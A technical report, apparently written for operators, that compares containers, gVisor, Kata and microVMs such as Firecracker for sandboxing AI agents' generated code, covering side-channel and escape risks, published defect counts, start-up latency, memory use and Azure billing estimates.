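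Some newer processors are not vulnerable to most MDS attacks, but new variants of Spectre keep appearing. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack in which a guest influences the processor's guesses while the VMM is running and reads the VMM's memory. It worked on several generations of AMD processors and one older Intel generation. Linux developers changed the kernel to clear the processor's record of past guesses after a guest stops and before the VMM runs. Operators therefore need to update kernels and firmware even if Firecracker hasn't changed.

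### Separate cores and dedicated machines

An operator can give each virtual machine its own cores for as long as it runs. Tenants then never share a core's internal buffers or branch predictor, which stops the attacks that Weissman and colleagues demonstrated between microVMs. Companies that rent out long-lived virtual machines often do this, but it suits agent sandboxes less well because they are idle most of the time. A server with 64 cores could run only 64 such sandboxes at once, while Amazon designed Firecracker to run thousands on one machine.

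Separate cores still share memory and usually the largest cache, so some slower side channels remain. Host code that serves a guest may also run on that guest's core, as in the VMScape attack.

A dedicated machine has no other tenants, which suits a bank that doesn't want a stranger's code on the same processor. But it doesn't separate the bank's own users from one another, and code that escapes can still reach anything the bank keeps on that machine.

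### A smaller interface to the host

The usual argument for virtual machines has three parts: the guest has a smaller interface to the host, an attacker has to defeat a second kernel, and the software has fewer defects. Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) collected evidence on the first part in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*. They ran four simple workloads (calculation, networking, memory use and file writing) for ten minutes each and recorded which of the host kernel's 806,318 lines ran.

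| | System calls allowed, out of about 350 | Host kernel lines used |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | no special limit | 63,163 |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 |
| Ordinary container | all but 44 | 90,595 |
| gVisor | 53, or 68 with the host's networking | 91,161 |

Firecracker could make less than an eighth as many kinds of system call as an ordinary container, but it used 85% as many lines of kernel code. Running a virtual machine requires kernel code that containers don't use, and the VMM still uses the host's disk and network. gVisor used slightly more lines than the container because the Sentry answers most system calls itself but relies on many of the same kernel functions to do so.

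This doesn't mean that gVisor is less safe than a container, because code coverage counts the lines that normal programs use, while an attacker looks for unusual ones. It also gives a line that runs once at start-up the same weight as a line that processes hostile data continuously. Firecracker, for instance, hardly used the host's memory management after start-up, and it handled files only as the contents of a virtual disk. The count also leaves out the VMM and the Sentry, where an attacker might find the first defect. Anjali and colleagues say that their small workloads give only a hint about security.

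The list of permitted system calls is a somewhat better guide because it limits hostile programs as well as normal ones. The lists have grown since 2020. In 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 55 permitted calls for Firecracker in E2B's software and 84 for gVisor. But system calls are only part of the interface, because a guest can also reach KVM directly by causing VM exits.

Williams, Koller and Lum (2018) argue in *Say Goodbye to Virtualization for a Safer Cloud* that developers can get a small interface without a virtual machine by moving parts of the kernel, such as its network code, into ordinary programs. gVisor takes much the same approach.

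### A second kernel to defeat

Podala Narasimha recommends gVisor or Kata because they add a second kernel, so one defect in Linux is usually not enough to reach the host. The argument is strong because Linux has far more published defects than any VMM.

If the generated code already runs as root in the guest, an attacker usually needs a usable defect only in the VMM to escape, not in the guest kernel as well. Suppose the chance of finding such a defect is 1 in 10 for each, and the two are independent. If the attacker needs both defects, the chance of an escape is 1 in 100. If the attacker needs only the VMM defect, the chance is 1 in 10.

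Two of the three microVM products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, Arrakis and Microsandbox, run code as root by default. Using an ordinary account inside the guest is an easy way to make the guest kernel a real barrier to attackers, though it makes installing system packages harder.

Filtering the VMM's system calls adds another obstacle to escape. E2B's Firecracker process had a filter on every thread, and Arrakis had one on 32 of its 33 threads. Microsandbox, which uses a small VMM called libkrun, had none.

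A separate kernel also hides details of the host. In 28 tests for such leaks, E2B and Microsandbox revealed nothing. Arrakis revealed the processor's model, and gVisor revealed two facts, including the host's total memory. Daytona, which uses ordinary containers, revealed ten, including the disks' serial numbers. These details don't let code escape, but they can help an attacker identify the machine and choose a suitable exploit.

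### Fewer published defects

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also counted the defects published between May 2024 and May 2026:

| Software | Published defects | Classed as possible escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 |
| runc | 4 | 4 |
| Linux kernel | about 3,500 | not classified |

The counts favour virtual machines less than they seem to. Firecracker relies on KVM, but KVM is part of Linux, so its defects are counted among the 3,500 instead of against Firecracker. Most of the 3,500 also can't be used to escape from a container, because they affect hardware or features that the container can't use. The kernel total keeps changing as the database adds old entries, and the figure for May 2025 rose from 28 to 86 within six weeks.

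The number of escapes also depends on how defects are classified. One of Firecracker's two possible escapes is the jailer defect CVE-2026-1386, which let an attacker overwrite files on the host. According to AWS, the attacker already had to be a local user on the host with access to the jailer's directories, so a hostile guest couldn't have escaped through this defect alone. Severity scores can also differ between databases. One gave Cloud Hypervisor's QCOW defect 7.2 out of 10 and another gave it 9.1, because they disagreed about whether an attacker needed local access.

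Above all, people find more defects where they look harder. Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to rank libkrun by its count of zero, because the project has no fuzzing of its own and has attracted little outside research. Neither Firecracker nor Cloud Hypervisor had a published guest-to-host escape in their earlier records. The cluster in 2026 might mean that the code got worse or that more people started testing it.

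### The case for gVisor and hardened containers

gVisor does well in this comparison. None of its three recent defects was an escape, and the only one on record dates from 2018, when a gap in its filter let a program rename files on the host. It is also the only one of the five products with continuous public fuzzing and a kernel separate from Linux.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tried 14 kernel features that attackers often use. gVisor let code reach 5 of them, E2B 7 and Arrakis 12. These counts overstate gVisor's advantage over virtual machines because the tests ran inside the sandbox, and in a microVM most of these requests reach the guest's kernel, not the host's.

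Ordinary containers isolate code better than their reputation suggests if the operator configures them carefully. User namespaces would have blocked two of the three runc defects, and a strict system call filter can block a program's access to most of the kernel. But an agent may run a compiler, a database and a browser in one session, and a filter that permits all of these can't be as strict as the one around Firecracker.

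Configuration can also make a container much weaker. Daytona's software starts its containers in privileged mode, which turns off Docker's usual system-call filter and AppArmor. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked seven protective controls and found that an operator could not enable five of them without changing Daytona's source code. Results for Daytona are therefore weak evidence about a container that runs as an ordinary user with Docker's default protections.

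For arbitrary code from many users, a virtual machine or gVisor is still the better choice, mainly because a Linux bug is then much less likely to give an attacker control of the host. The evidence doesn't settle which of the two is safer.

### Fixes that don't reach the machine

A fix helps only after the operator installs it, and sandbox makers differ greatly in how quickly they pass fixes on. All the runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor advisories in the two-year count came with a fixed release on the same day. But in May 2026, Arrakis still included a version of Cloud Hypervisor that its developers had last updated in February 2025, so it lacked both of that year's Cloud Hypervisor fixes.

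Customers of a hosted service often can't check which version of the isolation software it runs. E2B publishes the software for people who want to run its sandboxes themselves, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov couldn't determine which Firecracker version E2B's own cloud uses. A company choosing a hosted sandbox should ask how soon the provider installs security fixes, and whether it also applies them to sandboxes that are already running.

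## Start-up time, memory, throughput and price compared

gVisor and virtual machines protect the host better than an ordinary container does, but they take longer to start and slow some programs down. Published start-up times range from under a thousandth of a second to more than 17 seconds, largely because people start and stop the clock at different moments.

### What happens before the first result

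Suppose an application asks for a new sandbox and sends it a Python program. Four things have to happen before the user sees anything:

1. The host creates the environment. For a virtual machine, this includes setting up memory, a disk and perhaps a network card.
2. The guest kernel boots. An ordinary container skips this step.
3. Python starts and loads the libraries that the program imports. If the container image or a library isn't on the host, the host has to download it first.
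4. The program runs, and its first result travels back to the application.

Warm pools and snapshots shorten start-up but don't make the program itself run faster. A warm pool boots each environment's kernel before the user arrives. Python may be running too, but without the particular libraries the program needs. Restoring a snapshot skips the boot, and also skips loading the libraries if the operator took the snapshot after importing them, but the host still has to create a virtual machine and read the saved memory.

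Amazon's 125 milliseconds for Firecracker is mostly the time the kernel takes to boot, while Microsoft's 0.9 milliseconds for Hyperlight is the time taken by a call into a virtual machine that had already been created. InfoQ reports that Azure Container Apps Express, which runs on Azure Sandboxes, starts in under a second, but this relies on a warm pool. In *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025), Firecracker took about 94 milliseconds to get a small program ready, or 30 if the microVM was configured in advance.

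For data analysis, preparing the libraries can take longer than starting the virtual machine. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, timed a sandbox whose image contained the large Python libraries pandas, PyTorch and NLTK. With nothing stored on the host and a network link of 1 gigabit per second, the sandbox took 17.4 seconds to get ready. Downloading and unpacking the layer with the libraries took 15.0 seconds, while starting the container and importing the libraries took 2.1.

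In a second test, the libraries were already on the server's disk, and the researchers imported each one separately in a new sandbox:

| | Time until the library was ready |
|---|---|
| From source code | 2.74 to 7.28 s |
| From code that Python had compiled in advance | 1.00 to 2.80 s |
| From a snapshot taken after the import | 0.29 to 0.42 s |

Compiling the libraries when building the image is therefore an easy improvement that needs no snapshots at all.

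Putting every popular library into one snapshot makes it larger and therefore slower to restore. Sivaraman and colleagues found that restoring a snapshot on their server took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds for each megabyte of memory. A library that occupies 200 MB would add 0.62 seconds to every start. If importing that library from disk takes 5 seconds, adding it to the snapshot reduces the average wait only when more than about one program in eight uses it. These sandboxes ran on gVisor, so the figures don't apply to a microVM that loads its memory page by page.

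### What an average wait hides

If a share *p* of requests gets a warm environment, the average wait is

average wait = *p* × warm delay + (1 − *p*) × cold delay.

Suppose 95% of users wait 0.2 seconds and the other 5% wait 5 seconds. The average wait is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.44 seconds, but the average alone doesn't show that one user in twenty waits 5 seconds.

More than half of that average comes from the few slow starts. Halving the warm delay to 0.1 seconds would lower the average only to about 0.35 seconds, whereas serving 99% of requests from the pool would lower it to about 0.25 seconds. An agent that requests a new environment for each of 20 programs has a 64% chance of at least one slow start, assuming that slow starts are independent. In practice they cluster when a rush of users empties the pool.

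Sivaraman and colleagues found a similar gap with their system, which picks the best of several snapshots for each program. The average wait was 0.77 seconds for programs like those the system was prepared for and 1.86 seconds for unfamiliar ones, of which one in twenty took more than 7.07 seconds. A buyer should therefore ask a provider for the 95th or 99th percentile as well as the average.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines on the same hardware

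*Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) recommends identical hardware, equal processors and memory, and recorded software versions for a fair test. Two papers come reasonably close, although in each case the testers were promoting their own system.

In January 2025, Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, compared Docker, gVisor, Kata and Firecracker with a virtual machine system from Edera, the company they work for. They used a physical server with an 8-core Intel Xeon processor at 3.2 GHz and 16 GB of memory. For most tests, each system got four processors and 4 GB, and the results are averages of five runs. The container images were already on the server. The start-up time covers everything up to a started container, and the processor test searches for prime numbers:

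| | Start-up | Processor test, events per second |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | 0.57 s | 368 |
| gVisor | 0.68 s | 367 |
| Kata | 1.91 s | 367 |
| Firecracker | 2.42 s | 184 |

The test description doesn't list the versions of these four systems. Kata used the Dragonball VMM instead of Cloud Hypervisor, which AKS uses, and ran without nested virtualization, so Kata pods on AKS may perform differently.

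Nanvix's developers published a second comparison in April 2026. They used a physical server with two 10-core Intel Xeon processors, 32 GiB of memory and hyperthreading turned off. They started a small web server written in Rust and measured the time from sending a request to receiving the reply, including the time to create a network device. They repeated the test 1,000 times with Firecracker 1.12.0, Cloud Hypervisor 45.0 and a gVisor release from May 2025:

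| | First reply, median | First reply, 99th percentile | First reply from a snapshot, median | Later replies, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux process, no sandbox | 3 ms | 19 ms | not tested | 0.12 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 1,186 ms | not tested | 0.39 ms |
| Firecracker | 1,055 ms | 1,098 ms | 69 ms | 0.24 ms |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 1,048 ms | 1,070 ms | 41 ms | 0.20 ms |

The start-up times in the two tables, one in seconds and the other in milliseconds, aren't directly comparable because the tests started different programs on different machines. In both, gVisor usually starts faster than a virtual machine that has to boot Linux. A virtual machine restored from a snapshot can start faster than gVisor, although the test didn't include a gVisor snapshot.

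Small details of the set-up affected the snapshot results. Firecracker needed a separate script to create its network device, and just calling the administrator command in that script added more than 10 milliseconds. Nanvix's developers changed Cloud Hypervisor to load memory only when the guest needed it. The difference between 69 and 41 milliseconds is therefore not a reason to choose one VMM over the other.

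gVisor's slowest starts were also as slow as those of the virtual machines. At least one start in a hundred took about 1.2 seconds, more than seven times the median, and the paper doesn't explain why.

### Calculations, files and network traffic

Most sandboxes barely slow pure calculation. In Moore and Zenla's processor test, Docker, gVisor and Kata performed within half a percent of each other. Firecracker performed only half as well, but Moore and Zenla suspect that their software used its four virtual processors badly, so the result is weak evidence of how Firecracker would perform with a better configuration.

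Compiling a large program puts more strain on a sandbox because it starts thousands of processes and reads and writes many files. Moore and Zenla compiled the Linux kernel with eight processors. Their own system took 5% longer than Docker and was "59% faster than gVisor, and 52% faster than Kata". If "faster" refers to speed, Kata took 1.6 times as long as Docker and gVisor 1.7 times, but if it refers to the reduction in time, Kata took 2.2 times as long and gVisor 2.6 times. The build didn't run on their Firecracker set-up.

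Part of the slowdown may come from the test setup. Each system got 16,384 MB for the build, which was all the memory in the server. A Kata guest with that much memory leaves almost nothing for the host, so Kata might have done better on a larger machine.

Starting a process was faster in Kata and Firecracker than in gVisor, which intercepts every system call. Virtual machines therefore have an advantage for work that makes many system calls but doesn't use virtual devices heavily.

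gVisor was slowest at serving web requests in both comparisons, but by very different amounts. In Moore and Zenla's test with nginx, a widely used web server, gVisor took 220 milliseconds where Docker took 15, and Kata was close to Docker. In the Nanvix test, gVisor took about three times as long as an unprotected process. The Nanvix test used a tiny program that only sent back 32 bytes, while nginx probably makes more system calls per request.

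Kata's throughput isn't always close to that of ordinary containers either. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) tested nginx on an Arm platform for confidential computing and found that Kata handled fewer requests than runc at almost every file size. Operators whose agents serve websites should test their own server in the sandbox they plan to use.

### Memory, and the effect of neighbours

Restoring microVMs from snapshots can save much of the memory they need for their own kernels. Nanvix's developers started copies of their small web server until they had used 1 GiB of memory. Each copy used roughly ten times as much memory in a freshly booted microVM as in Nanvix, but only about 1.4 to 2 times as much in a microVM restored from a snapshot. The developers call this the best case for snapshots because every copy ran the same program.

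Leaving out Linux saves memory too. *Offering Microsecond-Scale Cross-VM Core Elasticity on Colocated Lightweight Virtual Machines* (2026) reports that the research system Hyperflux needed 3.2 MB per virtual machine, that Hyperlight needed a similar amount, and that Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor needed considerably more.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trains its agents in ordinary containers and Firecracker microVMs. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its servers can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. With about 250 TB of memory across nearly 160 servers, that comes to roughly 0.5 GB for each container and 2 GB for each microVM. DeepSeek uses microVMs for different work, such as security tasks and agents that operate a desktop, so this isn't a controlled comparison. It does show that hundreds of microVMs can share a server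 if most of them are waiting for a model to respond.

Programs sharing a server can slow each other down even when there is enough memory for all of them. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program for 80 minutes and, every ten minutes, added a competing program that kept requesting memory, up to a total of seven competitors. Ordinary containers and gVisor slowed down as the load grew, because their requests competed for the same locks in the host's kernel. Firecracker was slower just after starting, while the host supplied its memory, but then stayed steady, which is an advantage for operators who need predictable performance on a busy server.

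### gVisor's overhead at a healthcare company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes security measures for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. It reports that gVisor adds about 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and makes reading a file from start to finish about 20 to 40% slower. Maiti considers both delays acceptable because a reply from the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds.

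The paper does not state the hardware, gVisor version, number of tests or method behind these figures. It also lists gVisor as part of the system the company was moving to, and none of the three virtual machine images the agents had used up to then included it. Maiti may have measured gVisor in a separate test, but the figures do not appear to come from the running agents and are best treated as estimates.

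The conclusion about model calls is still reasonable, since even 5 milliseconds would lengthen a 500-millisecond reply by only 1%. It doesn't extend to a build that opens thousands of small files, because that differs from reading one large file from start to finish.

### When the model hides the delay

Suppose an agent works in 20 steps. In each step the model takes 10 seconds to write a program, and the program runs for 1 second, so the task takes 220 seconds. If a sandbox takes 2 seconds to start, using one sandbox for the whole task adds less than 1% to that time, while starting a new one for every step adds 18%.

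The agent could avoid even that delay by starting the next sandbox while the model is still writing. *SpecBox* (2026) proposes doing this with software that guesses which kind of sandbox the model will need. A wrong guess wastes some computing power but doesn't change the result.

The same delay matters much more with a faster model. If the model needed only 1 second per step, the 20 steps would take 40 seconds, and starting a new sandbox each time, at 2 seconds per start, would double that to 80. Hyperlight, warm pools and snapshots therefore help most with short calls to a fast model.

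In measurements of coding agents, the model took a large share of the time, but not always most of it. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that running tools took 39% of the time on average, and *TomasuLLM* (2026) found 35% and 40% on two well-known sets of programming tasks. *AgentCgroup* (2026) also counted the time to set up the container and the agent, which took 31 to 48% of the whole task, compared with 40 to 45% for the model. Its tasks lasted 5 to 11 minutes, so set-up took minutes, too long to finish while the model was generating a reply.

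Some of the delay in running a program has nothing to do with the sandbox. *TraceLab* (2026) examined 253,391 tool calls by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and compared how long each call took from outside with how long the tool reported. The median difference was 0.13 seconds, but for one call in a hundred it was 10 seconds or more. The paper tentatively attributes many of the long delays to waiting for someone to approve a command, which a faster sandbox wouldn't shorten.

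The delay from installing packages is harder to hide because the agent often doesn't know at the start which ones it will need. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent imported new packages after its first step. Downloads cause longer delays when many sandboxes start at once. In a test by Huang and colleagues, downloading whole images in advance made a batch of work take 1.7 times as long as fetching only the parts that programs used.

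Large builds are the clearest case where isolation itself slows an agent down. If tools take 39% of a coding task's time and a sandbox makes them run 1.6 times as long, the lower estimate for Kata in the kernel build, the whole task takes 23% longer. In one of *TomasuLLM*'s tasks, tools took 74% of the time, and the same slowdown would add 44%. Agents that operate a graphical desktop can also spend a large share of their time in the sandbox. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), the desktop sandbox took over 70% of one such agent's time.

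### Counting billable hours

Azure's rates vary by region and over time, so it is more useful to calculate the hours each service would bill and multiply them by the current rate. Two examples show how much the total depends on idle time.

In the first case, a company runs 10,000 programs a day for 3 seconds each, which takes only 8.3 hours of computing in total. In the second, 100 people each keep a workspace open for 8 hours but use it for only one hour, in 20 bursts of 3 minutes with about 21 minutes between them.

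The calculation assumes the following:

- Each environment has one processor core and 2 GB of memory.
- Dynamic sessions use the built-in interpreter, which Microsoft bills in one-hour increments.
- An Azure sandbox takes 2 seconds to create and delete, and Azure bills only for the seconds it is running.
- Each Kata node has 8 cores and 32 GB, of which 7 cores and 28 GiB are available to pods.
- Each Kata pod needs 2 GiB plus the 256 MiB of overhead in Microsoft's table.

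| Hours billed per day | Dynamic sessions | Azure Sandboxes | Kata node pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 short runs, careful set-up | 1,000 session-hours | 14 sandbox-hours | 48 node-hours |
| 10,000 short runs, wasteful set-up | 10,000 session-hours | 181 sandbox-hours | 48 node-hours |
| 100 workspaces, careful set-up | 800 session-hours | 133 sandbox-hours | 72 node-hours |
| 100 workspaces, wasteful set-up | 900 session-hours | 433 sandbox-hours | 216 node-hours |

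For the short runs, the careful set-up with dynamic sessions runs ten programs from the same conversation in one session. The wasteful set-up starts a new session for each program, and each session is billed for a whole hour. With Azure Sandboxes, the careful set-up deletes each sandbox as soon as the application has the result, while the wasteful one leaves it idle for 60 seconds until Azure suspends it. If Azure turns out to bill at least a minute per sandbox, the billed time for the careful Sandboxes set-up would rise from 14 hours to 167.

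The Kata pool has two nodes running day and night, the second in case the first fails. Each node can hold seven pods if every pod gets a full core, which is enough even if 2,000 of the programs arrive in one hour. The programs use about 2% of the cores the company pays for.

For the workspaces, a dynamic session must stay alive between bursts, so the developer has to set the cooldown to more than 21 minutes. The company then pays for all 8 hours, or 9 if the cooldown is an hour and the application doesn't delete the sessions. An Azure sandbox can stop between bursts, so it runs for 80 minutes a day with a 60-second timeout, or 260 minutes with a 10-minute timeout. The company should also budget for storing the saved memory and disks.

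On Kata, the workspaces stay in memory all day. If each pod reserves half a core but can use a whole one, 12 fit on a node, so the company needs nine nodes. Microsoft advises against reserving less processor time than the limit, but the risk is reasonable when only about one workspace in eight is active at a time. Turning the nodes off after work cuts the cost by two thirds.

The columns use different units because a node has eight cores and an Azure sandbox in this example has one. With the careful set-ups, Azure Sandboxes would cost less than Kata unless their price per core-hour was about 28 times Kata's for the short runs, or more than 4 times Kata's for the workspaces. Dynamic sessions would cost less than Kata only if the price of a session-hour was less than about a twentieth of the price of a node-hour for the short runs, or a tenth for the workspaces.

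Staff time can change the result. Suppose looking after the Kata nodes takes 10 hours a month at $80 an hour, or $800. Spread over the 1,440 node-hours for the short runs, that adds 56 cents per node-hour, which may be more than the node costs. If the hosted services need only 2 hours a month, they save $640 a month in staff time. But a company that already runs hundreds of Kata nodes may need hardly any extra staff time and have enough idle capacity to run all 10,000 programs without another node.

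Kata can be much more expensive on a cloud where it needs a whole physical server. Moore and Zenla put the price of Amazon's cheapest physical servers at more than $4 an hour in early 2025. Running two around the clock would cost over $5,700 a month. Each can run far more pods than a small Azure node, so the price makes sense only for a company with enough work to fill the server.
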